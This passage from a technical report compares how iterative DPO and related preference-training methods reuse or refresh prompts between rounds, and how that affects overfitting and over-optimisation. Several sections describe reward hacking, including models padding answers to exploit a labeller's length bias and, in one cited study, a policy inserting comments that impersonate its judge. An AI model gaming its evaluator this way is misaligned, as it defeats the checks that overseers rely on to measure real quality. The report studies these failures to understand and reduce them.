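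When PairRM judged the models, each round beat the one before for all three methods, and IPO's third-round model beat SPPO's. GPT-4 Turbo ranked SPPO's higher. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers, which would make its decline over-optimisation. Length can't explain everything, though, because DPO's and SPPO's answers were almost equally long after three rounds, yet their corrected win rates differed by more than 6 points.

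Snorkel's own model used the same starting model, labeller and loss as the DPO run but scored 26.39%, about 4 points higher. That difference is larger than any change between rounds in the DPO row, so details such as the learning rate and checkpoint choice evidently matter at least as much as adding or removing a round.

### A check for over-optimisation

Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether SPPO had over-optimised its model against PairRM. They had each model write 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, and PairRM chose one. If a model had already gained all it could from PairRM, the chosen answers should be no better than its ordinary ones. Choosing answers this way raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.34 points for the starting model, 3.57 for Snorkel's and 3.6 for the third-round SPPO model. They concluded that SPPO had not caused over-optimisation.

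The test is sensible, since it shows whether PairRM can still pick out the better of the model's current answers. SPPO's gain from choosing among 16 answers was 3.9 points after the first round, 4.3 after the second and 3.6 after the third, with no clear trend. But the test can miss exploitation that has already happened, because PairRM can still pick the best of 16 answers that are all padded in the same way. Wu and colleagues report no such test for their DPO and IPO runs, which did decline, so there is no evidence that it would have caught the decline.

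### When fresh prompts didn't stop a decline

As SPPO's AlpacaEval scores on Llama-3-8B rose, its scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. Chen and colleagues evaluated the released models and found Arena-Hard scores of 31.0%, 30.1% and 29.8% over the three rounds, and MT-Bench scores of 8.01, 7.97 and 7.93. They call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points when the sampling error on 500 queries is about 2 points.

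They blame the labeller. PairRM often gives extreme win probabilities to two answers that mean nearly the same thing, and SPPO then pushes the model hard to separate them. Their remedy, S-SPPO, shrinks the target towards a tie when the answers are similar:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big)$$

S is the similarity of the two answers, measured by a separate text-embedding model. When S is 0.9, an estimated win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. With these changes, the Arena-Hard scores were 30.0%, 30.6% and 31.5%, and the final length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 40.95% instead of 38.77%.

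The prompts were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the labels and the loss. Chen and colleagues call the original decline overfitting, but under this report's definitions, fitting a labeller's systematic overconfidence is closer to over-optimisation.

### Three policies in one project

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of how developers choose prompts, in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. They trained models on maths and programming problems, mostly without human-checked answers. For maths, they sampled many solutions from the model and treated the most common final answer as correct. For code, they ran many of the model's programs on the same inputs and did the same with the outputs. A solution that agreed with the majority could then be preferred over one that didn't. They used three prompt policies, depending on how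 many problems they had.

For Llama-3.1-8B they split about 790,000 maths problems into five parts of about 160,000, one per round. They give policy shift as the reason. If the starting model answered every problem before training began, those answers would become increasingly out of date as training changed the model. Splitting the set let the updated model write the answers for the next part. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose in each of the five rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%.

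For Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in maths, they used the same 300,000 problems in every round because the set was smaller, and stopped when accuracy stopped improving. MATH accuracy went from 66.7% to 67.8%, 68.6% and then 68.2%. They also tried the 790,000-problem collection, but it brought no improvement, and they note that Mathstral had already been trained on it. Prompts that no preference round has used can therefore still be familiar to the model.

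For code, they mixed old and new prompts. The first round used 5,000 problems, the second added 9,000, and the third added 6,400. They had too few problems to set the old ones aside, but had the current model write new solutions to them to stay close to on-policy training. The share of programs that passed every test on a held-out benchmark rose from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%.

The order of the data also mattered. Mathstral was trained on 500,000 problems with answers from GPT-4o and 300,000 that the model labelled itself. After two rounds, it scored 67.8% on MATH when the GPT-4o answers came first and 65.2% when the order was reversed. The paper recommends using the best-labelled data first.

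### Running out of useful prompts

Jiao and colleagues also write that "iterative training on fixed prompt set will lead to overfitting", but they go on to describe a different problem. A preference pair for a maths problem needs one correct answer and one wrong one. As the model improves, it stops giving any wrong answers to more and more problems, and it never gives a correct answer to very hard ones.

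If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes ten independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong answer to form a preference pair is 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is over 99% when p is 0.5, 65% when p is 0.9, and 10% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The model learns from the problems in between, and fewer of them remain after each round.

New problems replenish the supply of preference pairs, which is a good reason to change prompts even if the model hasn't memorised anything. This reason applies most directly when answers are simply right or wrong. In open-ended chat, a reward model can almost always rank one answer above another, although the ranking means less as the answers become more alike.

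Jiao and colleagues give little evidence for their claim about overfitting. They cite the share of the model's own test cases that were correct, which rose from 62.7% to 66.8% and then stayed there. This figure measures label quality, and it comes from the code runs, where the prompt set grew every round. They don't compare accuracy on training problems with accuracy on new ones.

### Keeping one fixed set

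In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues deliberately used the same prompts in every round. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat for four rounds on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and the researchers formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with one solution that reached the known answer and one that didn't. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

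The training problems were reused because they came with correct answers, so no reward model was needed. New problems would have required a language model to check the solutions, which language models do unreliably.

Test accuracy was 55.6% before training and 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the four rounds. The error rate fell by 39% in the first round, 18% in the second, 14% in the third and less than 3% in the fourth. Pang and colleagues suggest that the gains levelled off partly because the prompts stayed the same. They had already tried to avoid a shortage of pairs by adding a human-written solution to the correct answers for every problem, and by sampling more randomly in the last two rounds in the hope of getting enough wrong answers.

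They also tested whether the later gains came just from having more pairs. Training on twice as many pairs in a single round gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. The improved model's answers to the same problems evidently helped more than extra answers from the original model. This is good evidence for generating new answers each round, but no run in the experiment used new problems.

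Pang and colleagues also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Without it, accuracy after one round was only 61.8%, and the correct solutions became less likely during training. Their results may therefore not carry over to plain DPO with reused prompts.

### Writing new prompts

A developer who runs out of prompts can also generate more. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts when given eight examples, six from a human-written set and two generated earlier by a model. Filters removed prompts that overlapped too closely with others, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. The model in training then wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of 5. The researchers averaged each answer's score over three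 attempts and discarded pairs of answers with equal scores.

The first DPO round used 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. (The paper counts the initial supervised training as the first iteration.) Yuan and colleagues aimed to create more training data for a model that improves as both writer and judge, and they don't mention overfitting as a reason for the new prompts. To avoid training for too long, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint.

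The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% before DPO to 15.38% and then 20.44%. These figures are not corrected for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so part of the gain may come from the judge's preference for long answers. Model-written prompts are new, but they resemble the examples given to the generator, so they may widen the range of topics less than the same number of prompts from real users.

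### Preference training in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 show that developers still use DPO alongside reinforcement learning, but several have replaced rounds with step-by-step online training. *Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral AI, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by online DPO for the ordinary chat models. The reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with GRPO and then online DPO, which is meant to improve conversation. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each one is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of labelling one answer the winner and the other the loser.

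Mistral found that this worked significantly better than offline DPO. It was particularly useful against endless repetition, because any answer stuck in a loop automatically lost. A fixed dataset of other models' answers would contain few examples of this model's own loops, so fresh answers mattered more than fresh prompts. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar online stage, chosen to avoid a mismatch between the training data and the model's own answers.

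*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open Swiss models, gives the most detail about prompts. Its developers ran preference training after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model went through online DPO once, with 242,688 prompts in batches of 256. Each of the 948 batches was in effect a tiny round with fresh prompts and on-policy answers, so there was little need to decide what to change between rounds.

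Online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so the developers first ran offline DPO on answers from 24 other models. Both stages used the same set of about 246,000 prompts, except that the online stage left out some long ones, so the model saw nearly every prompt twice, with different answers each time. Its average across their benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 61.2% over the two stages, and the share of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. The smaller model, which saw each prompt once, improved from 49.3% to 54.8%. Reusing the prompts once clearly didn't seriously harm the larger model, but the developers don't report a version with separate prompts for each stage.

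DPO can also come before reinforcement learning, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), where it follows training on other models' outputs. On one benchmark, accuracy fell by 2.3 points during DPO and then rose by 10.6 points in the first reinforcement learning run.

Training in separate rounds is now used mainly in research papers and specialised applications. *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) trains a model in rounds to write supplementary text for an agent's tasks, and the latest model generates the data for each round. The paper allows at most 20 pairs of each type so that no one type dominates. Developers of closed models publish much less about their training, so their practice may differ.

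### The recipes compared

| Recipe | Prompts per round | Fresh or reused | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | 20,000 | Fresh | None |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO | About 20,000 | Fresh | Avoid overfitting; match Snorkel |
| Chen and colleagues, S-SPPO | About 20,000 | Fresh | Prevent overfitting |
| Jiao and colleagues, large maths set | About 160,000 | Fresh | Limit policy shift |
| Jiao and colleagues, smaller maths set | 300,000 | Reused, new answers | Smaller dataset |
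| Jiao and colleagues, code | 5,000, rising to about 20,000 | Mixed, new answers | Little data; stay close to on-policy |
| Pang and colleagues | About 7,500 | Reused, new answers | Correct answers already known |
| Yuan and colleagues | Enough for 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 | Fresh, model-written | Create more training data |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 8B | 242,688 in one online pass | Fresh | None |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B | About 246,000 offline, then 242,688 online | Reused, new answers | None for the prompts; offline stage added to fix brittle answers |

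## Do new prompts prevent the failures?

Changing the prompts between rounds should limit the damage from mistakes that a labeller makes on particular prompts. It should do little about mistakes the labeller makes on every prompt, such as overrating long answers, because a model that learns to pad its answers will pad them on new prompts too. Published experiments mostly fit this account, but none appears to compare two runs that differ only in whether the prompts repeat, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

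### The argument for fresh prompts

The argument starts by splitting a labeller's score into the gold reward and two errors:

$$r(x,y) = g(x,y) + s(y) + e(x,y)$$

The shared error s depends only on the answer. The usual example is a bias toward length, which raises the score of a long answer to any prompt. The specific error e affects only one prompt. For example, the reward model might overrate the answer about fish for "Why is the sea salty?" but score answers to other questions correctly.

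If a prompt is reused in a later round with the same labeller, training again pushes the model towards the labeller's specific error on that prompt. Fresh prompts expose the model to each specific error in only one round, which should limit overfitting and the part of over-optimisation that depends on particular prompts. The error shared across prompts is present in every round, whichever prompts the developer picks.

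Suppose the training set includes the salty-sea prompt and "Why are there tides?" On each, the model initially gives a sound answer 80% of the time, a padded version of it 10% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward model scores the padded and wrong answers 1 point above the sound one. It overrates padding on every prompt, while the two wrong answers (blaming fish for the salt and wind for the tides) are separate mistakes. With β = 1 and a moving reference, each round on a prompt makes an overrated answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the sound one. Suppose also that the habit of padding spreads to all prompts, while training on one wrong answer has no effect on other prompts.

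One developer uses both prompts in all three rounds. Another uses the sea prompt in round 1, the tides prompt in round 2 and unrelated prompts in round 3.

| Round | Reused, either prompt: padded | Reused, either prompt: wrong | Fresh, sea: padded | Fresh, sea: wrong | Fresh, tides: padded | Fresh, tides: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 23% | 9% |
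| 2 | 32% | 32% | 41% | 15% | 41% | 15% |
| 3 | 42% | 42% | 65% | 9% | 65% | 9% |

The model ends up giving wrong answers 42% of the time with reused prompts and 9% of the time with fresh ones. Fresh prompts do not prevent padding, however. Padded answers outnumber sound ones by 2.5 to 1 under both schedules, and with fresh prompts the model began padding its answer about tides before it had trained on that prompt.

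By the same arithmetic, the model pads 69% of its answers to a prompt that neither developer used and gives the wrong answer 3% of the time after three rounds. Both figures are the same under either schedule. This weakens the argument for fresh prompts, because users mostly ask questions that were not in the training set. If each specific error affected only the prompt where it was learned, fresh prompts would only protect answers that few people ever request.

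Fresh prompts help users only if specific errors also slightly affect answers to similar prompts. For example, rewarding the fish answer might make the model more inclined to give whimsical explanations of rivers and lakes. These side effects tend to point in different directions for different prompts, so they partly cancel, as the errors of independently trained reward models do. Three rounds on the same prompts produce three times the side effect of one round, while three rounds on different prompts produce about √3, or 1.7, times as much, which is 42% less. On this reasoning, fresh prompts give the ordinary benefit of training on more varied data, and the benefit grows slowly with the number of rounds.

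### Which errors carry over to other prompts

The argument depends on how many of a labeller's errors are of each kind. The best evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement and set aside half the problems for validation.

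On the validation problems, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. This trick works on any problem, so it is an almost pure example of a shared error.

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a random 20% of the problems, with every other setting the same. For the same number of training steps, each problem would come up five times as often. Training reward rose faster, but validation reward rose more slowly after an initial period and validation accuracy was lower, so repetition did hurt. With an automatic answer checker instead of the judge, the smaller problem set produced a much larger gap between training and validation scores than it did with the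 judge. Their explanation is that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

If that is right, a wider range of prompts helps a model learn real skills more than it stops the model from exploiting a judge. The experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and variety, because the smaller set had both more repetition and less variety. It also had no rounds, but it is the closest published approximation to the missing test.

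The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a second copy of the policy criticised each solution before the judge voted. Peak accuracy was about 2 points higher, which closed 45% of the gap to training with the answer checker, and accuracy didn't decline afterwards. The problems were the same with and without the critic.

The judge also mattered more than the prompts in a study of online DPO. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the judge while keeping the prompt pool, starting model and training budget fixed. With a weak judge based on the small language model DeBERTa, models trained to be harmless often won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model, according to that same judge, but their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10%. Stronger judges produced smaller apparent gains and less damage.

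Oh and colleagues did find one case in which the choice of prompts and pairs made a large difference. They compared random selection with an active method, which picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the DeBERTa judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across runs, while the active method lowered it by 0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for the other models, and the active method took about 20 times as long per update.

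### New answers to old prompts

Most developers who reuse prompts sample new answers to them, so a reused prompt may not bring back the same labelling error. The labeller's mistake is about a particular answer, which the model may not write again.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a high-quality answer never appears in the preference data, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. By the same reasoning, an overrated bad answer does no harm until someone samples it. The theorem is an idealisation, since the probability of unlabelled answers does drift in a real network. But it explains why it matters which answers appear in the data.

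Suppose the labeller overrates one particular answer to each prompt, and the model writes that answer 2% of the time. If the developer samples five answers per prompt, the overrated one appears for about 10% of the prompts. Over three rounds with 100 fresh prompts each, the model would write the overrated answer to about 29 prompts. With the same 100 prompts in every round, it would do so for about 26, even if training didn't change how often it wrote those answers. Fresh prompts therefore don't reduce the number of labelling errors that appear in the model's samples.

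New prompts do stop training from returning to prompts where an overrated answer has already won a comparison. Winning makes that answer more likely. In the exact solution with β = 1 and a 1-point advantage, its share rises from 2% to about 5%, and the chance that it appears among the next five answers rises from 10% to 24%. New answers to the same prompts therefore protect less against errors the model has already begun to exploit than against other errors.

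Old prompts also seem to stay useful for at least a few rounds if new answers are generated for them. Pang and colleagues made gains on unchanged prompts, as did Fu and Xue with clean labels.

### What else changes when a developer splits the prompts

Developers usually get fresh prompts by dividing a fixed collection among the rounds. This changes more than how often prompts are repeated. For example, a developer might have 60,000 prompts, make one preference pair from each prompt used in a round, and update the model once per 100 pairs.

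| Schedule over three rounds | Distinct prompts | Uses of each prompt | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different 20,000 each round | 60,000 | 1 | 600 |
| All 60,000 every round | 60,000 | 3 | 1,800 |
| The same 20,000 every round | 20,000 | 3 | 600 |

If the split schedule beats the one that uses all 60,000 prompts every time, this may be because it trained the model a third as much. In that case, a developer could get the same protection by stopping earlier. If it beats the one that repeats 20,000 prompts, the amount of training is equal, but the model has seen three times as many different prompts, so the gain might come from wider coverage rather than from avoiding repeated errors.

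Splitting the preference data can help even when no prompt would have repeated. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. It reports an average score of 61.01 on an in-house benchmark when the researchers trained on three parts of the data in sequence, compared with 59.27 for single-stage DPO. The 1.7-point gain has more to do with training in stages than with new prompts.

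In *AIPO*, a study of iterative DPO at ByteDance, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that dividing a fixed number of preference pairs into more rounds gave a higher peak and steadier training. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round because even smaller rounds brought only marginal gains. The model wrote new instructions for every round in all these runs, so the advantage of shorter rounds came from more recent answers and a more recent reference model.

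The evidence on prompt coverage is mixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that, for a training set of a given size, reward models did better when trained on more maths questions than on more solutions per question, and the benefit grew almost linearly with the number of questions. This supports collecting new prompts for a reward model, but it doesn't show that the policy needs them too.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports no improvement from 5 million new prompts collected for the policy, covering maths, coding, creative writing and other tasks. The model's answers to about 90% of them already scored above 0.5, which suggested that they were better than the reference answers. The researchers therefore selected the prompts with the lowest scores. New prompts help when the model still answers them badly, and a random new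 third of an existing collection may contain few such prompts.

Small collections are the hardest to split. A developer who divides 6,000 prompts among three rounds has 2,000 pairs for each, or 20 updates in the example above, which may be too few to change the model. Jiao and colleagues reused their smaller sets instead of splitting them. A developer can instead use a model to write more prompts. In one round of DPO by Shen and colleagues, instructions that the model wrote itself gave a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.7% for the original UltraFeedback prompts. The MT-Bench score was slightly lower, at 6.4 compared with 6.5.

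### Experiments that varied the prompts

Ant Group, which trained its Ling models with DPO, makes the most direct statement against repeated prompts. In an early experiment described in its technical report, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the team added repeated prompts to the preference data, with new answers sampled at several temperatures, hoping this would let the model explore more. Performance declined slightly compared with the original dataset, and the team recommends diverse and unique prompts instead.

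The report gives no figures for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the decline was larger than the noise. The repeats were also within a single dataset, not across rounds, so the model had no chance to improve between uses of a prompt. The added answers were sampled at other temperatures, which may have lowered their quality, and the larger dataset probably meant more training. The result is a reason to prefer a new prompt over a second pair for an old one, other things being equal, but it is weak evidence that reusing a prompt in a later round does harm.

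Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA ran cleaner experiments, in which the same 340-billion-parameter reward model labelled and graded the answers, so the proxy and gold rewards were identical. If a model's score on new prompts had fallen, the cause could not have been exploitation of the labeller's errors. It would probably have been overfitting or a drift towards unlabelled answers.

No such fall occurred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three rounds of DPO, sampling new answers each time. The first round used 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the second used 100,000 new ones, and the third mixed 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first round. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

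| Round | Prompts | New prompts from the same source | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 new | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 100,000 new | 76.1% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 50,000 new, 50,000 reused | 83.0% | 84.5% |

Reusing half the prompts in the third round didn't prevent a further gain. On prompts from the same source, the third round's gain in average reward was about twice the second round's, but on AlpacaEval prompts it was only a quarter as large. No third-round run used 100,000 new prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether reusing prompts reduced the gain.

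They also tested how much the source of the prompts matters. They trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter model on the real conversations and another on synthetic prompts, with three runs of each. On held-out prompts from real conversations, the version trained on real prompts had a win rate of 70.5%, and the version trained on synthetic prompts had 67.3%. On AlpacaEval, the synthetic version did better, with 73.3% against 71.6%. So a model does slightly better, by 2 or 3 points, on prompts that resemble its training prompts, which is a mild form of overfitting.

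A flawed labeller lowered win rates far more. In a separate experiment, they trained a new reward model on the large reward model's preferences, then optimised policies against the new model with a step-by-step online method. The new model's scores kept rising while the large model's fell. The 8-billion-parameter policy finished with a win rate of 57.3%, compared with 78.6% when it trained directly on the large model's scores. The 70-billion-parameter policy finished with 52.9%, compared with 85.7%. The comparison with the prompt experiment is rough because the training algorithms differed, but these losses of 21 and 33 points are much larger than the 3-point loss there.

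### Length keeps growing when the prompts change

The shared error that researchers have measured most often is a preference for longer answers. If the argument is right, answers should keep getting longer even when every round has new prompts, and Shen and colleagues observed this. In their pipeline, the latest model wrote new instructions for each round and PairRM ranked the answers. Performance improved overall, but answers eventually grew so long that further progress stopped.

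In one round of their training, answers grew much longer when the model wrote its own training answers, but having it write the prompts as well had almost no further effect on length. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, used PairRM as the labeller throughout, and changed one ingredient at a time. With UltraFeedback's prompts and its ready-made answers, the trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters. When the model wrote the training answers itself, the average rose 35% to 2,198. When it wrote the prompts too, the average was 2,130.

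They attribute part of the problem to the loss. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt are very alike, with an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback's pairs, which came from different models. PairRM has difficulty ranking such similar answers, but the loss pushes them apart anyway, which is the problem that S-SPPO addresses. They adjusted the loss to push harder when the reference model already agreed with the labeller's ranking and more gently when it didn't, and added a term that keeps the preferred answers likely. For the same increase in length, the new loss performed better than DPO. If the loss causes some of the growth, the labeller's errors don't explain all of it, but new prompts fail to prevent it either way.

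Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how answer length grew over three rounds. They trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model to label preferences. With ordinary iterative DPO, answers to AlpacaEval questions reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The raw win rate was 57.6%, and the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 18.1% after three rounds of DPO and 22.1% after a single round.

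They drew all their prompts from one collection and don't say whether the rounds shared any, so this is not a test of fresh prompts. What it does show is that a developer can stop the growth without touching the prompts. From the second round on, they added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

As before, m is the implicit reward gap, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. With the paper's α of 0.02, if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 2 points to the gap and lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight is 0.88. After three rounds, the model's answers averaged 2,045 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 50.5%.

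The penalty removes only one shared error. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, which had no penalty, and then fell to 66.4% and 65.8%. Similarly, in Ant Group's experiments, length-regularised DPO shortened the answers but did worse than plain DPO, particularly on maths and coding, perhaps because hard problems need long solutions.

The same pattern appeared in the comparison runs for SPPO, where DPO and IPO got worse even with new prompts. The declines might have been larger with reused prompts.

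### Training on a single problem

Training on one prompt thousands of times tests whether repeating prompts is harmful in itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths on copies of a single problem. The model wrote 1,024 new solutions at every step, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

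Training on a single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same 73.6%. The model solved its training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. It eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on one problem and 1,800 on another, its solutions to the training problem became a mixture of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

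One of the problems that worked well has a slightly wrong answer key. It asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail, and the final step is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so its usual answer counted as wrong. More than a million attempts at this problem pushed the model towards 12.8, but its accuracy on other problems still rose. This was only a rounding error, but it fits the idea that errors learned on one prompt can stay confined to that prompt.

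A reward based on an answer key has no bias towards, say, longer answers, so repeating prompts has no shared error to compound. The training signal also fades once the model has learned the problem. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others in its group, so a group of eight correct solutions gives no signal, just as a problem that the model always solves yields no preference pairs. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports this weakening in its own single-problem runs. A reward model nearly always scores one answer above another, so DPO keeps updating the model even when the answers are all good and the differences between their scores may mostly reflect the labeller's errors.

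Prompts still matter when the reward is checkable. Much of the gain came from drawing out abilities the model already had. A term that encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 for the full method. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only when the model was already well suited to the task. The models barely improved on difficult logic puzzles, which did not suit them. This may also be why Kenton and colleagues saw clear overfitting with the answer checker on 20% of their problems, since their model had to learn to solve harder problems.

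There is also disagreement about long runs. According to *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), reinforcement learning on a single example often leads to severe overfitting or a worse policy if training continues long enough. The researchers instead used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Their students trained on one problem for 2,000 steps, improving for the first 300 and then staying level. The researchers suggest that this is because the loss shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. A fading reward has the same advantage, which ordinary DPO lacks.

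### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of reusing prompts between rounds. An experiment that did would not be expensive by current standards. It could use a model of about 8 billion parameters and 60,000 prompts, and run for six rounds because declines in earlier work often began in the third.

Two runs would start with the same round on the same 10,000 prompts. After that, one would use 10,000 new prompts each round and the other would reuse the original 10,000. The runs would otherwise be identical, with five new answers per prompt from the current model, the same fixed labeller, the same rule for the reference model, and the same number of updates. A third run would use new prompts that only paraphrase the original 10,000. If it did as badly as the run with reused prompts, the problem would be narrow coverage rather than repeated wording.

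After each round, the researchers would sample new answers to the first-round prompts and to several thousand prompts that no run had trained on. The labeller and a gold measure that doesn't share the labeller's biases, ideally people, would score both sets. Different causes would produce different patterns in the scores.

| Cause of the decline | Reused run, gold score on first-round prompts | Reused run, both scores on new prompts |
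|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Same as the fresh run or higher | Lower than the fresh run |
| Prompt-specific labeller errors | Lower than the fresh run | Same or slightly lower, depending on how far the errors leak |
| Shared labeller errors | Same as the fresh run | Same as the fresh run, with proxy rising and gold falling in both |

Repeating the whole design with the gold measure as the labeller, as Sun and colleagues did, would remove the labeller's errors. Any advantage that fresh prompts still had would have to come from less overfitting or better coverage.

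The effect may be small, so the test would need to be large. With 5,000 new prompts, a 2-point difference between two win rates is about two standard errors. Variation between training runs could easily exceed 2 points, as the 14-point spread in Oh and colleagues' results shows, so each version would need to be trained with several random seeds.

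## Reusing answers and preference pairs

A model can train on the same example many times even if the prompts change every round. For example, a developer can turn 20,000 new prompts into 20,000 preference pairs, then run DPO over those pairs twice, ten times, or again in every later round. Reusing pairs is a separate choice from reusing a prompt with new answers, and it carries different risks.

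Developers reuse answers in three ways. Some make several passes (epochs) over one round's pairs, which can lead the model to memorise them. Some keep pairs from earlier rounds in a growing pool, which adds more passes over the older pairs and means training on stale answers. In online reinforcement learning, some store answers and train on them again later. Staleness is usually the bigger concern there because the model changes quickly.

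### Several passes over one round's pairs

Memorisation does the most damage when some labels are wrong. Suppose a labeller ranks one kind of pair correctly 90% of the time. If the model trains on each pair once, it can learn only the general tendency, and DPO settles at an implicit reward gap of about 2.2 in favour of the better answer. At that gap, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1 in the gradient and a mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.9. The 10% of pairs that are mislabelled therefore cancel out the other 90%, and the gap stops growing. On later passes, the model can start to memorise individual pairs. It can then lower the loss by widening the gap on correctly labelled pairs and reversing it on mislabelled ones, but neither change helps with new prompts.

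Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, tested an extreme case of reuse. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, training it 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data in the ordinary way. Its maths performance never recovered. They call this primacy bias, a term from reinforcement learning for overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. In iterative training, the overfitting also affects the next round, because the overfitted model writes the answers for it.

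The proposed remedy, LoRR, trains the model on each batch of prompts a moderate number of times, in passes called replays. Before each replay, the model writes five new answers to every prompt and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Training then uses either this new pair or the original pair from the dataset, chosen at random. With three replays, the share of original pairs falls from 83% to 50%. LoRR also moves part of the network's weights halfway back to their starting values before each update, and gradually mixes in supervised training on the preferred answer.

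On a set of six maths tests, two, three or five replays worked better than one, but ten replays made the model worse, even with the resets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, which is a natural explanation because a prompt's original pair comes up about seven times on average over ten replays. Compounding may also have contributed. LoRR replaces the reference model with the current policy after every replay, and its β is only 0.01, so ten replays apply the same labeller's preferences ten times.

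The benefit of moderate replay is less certain than the harm from extreme replay. With the Llama model, average accuracy on the six tests was 26.1% after ordinary DPO and 28.4% with LoRR, but DPO with β raised to 0.5 reached 27.5%. With a Qwen 2.5 model, DPO with a β of 1 reached 39.6%. LoRR's average for that model is 39.9% in one comparison and 38.0% in another, a difference due to four problems on two small tests. Across five sizes of Qwen3 model, LoRR beat DPO by 12.5 points at 14 billion parameters but lost by 2.4 points at 8 billion.

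### A growing pool of pairs

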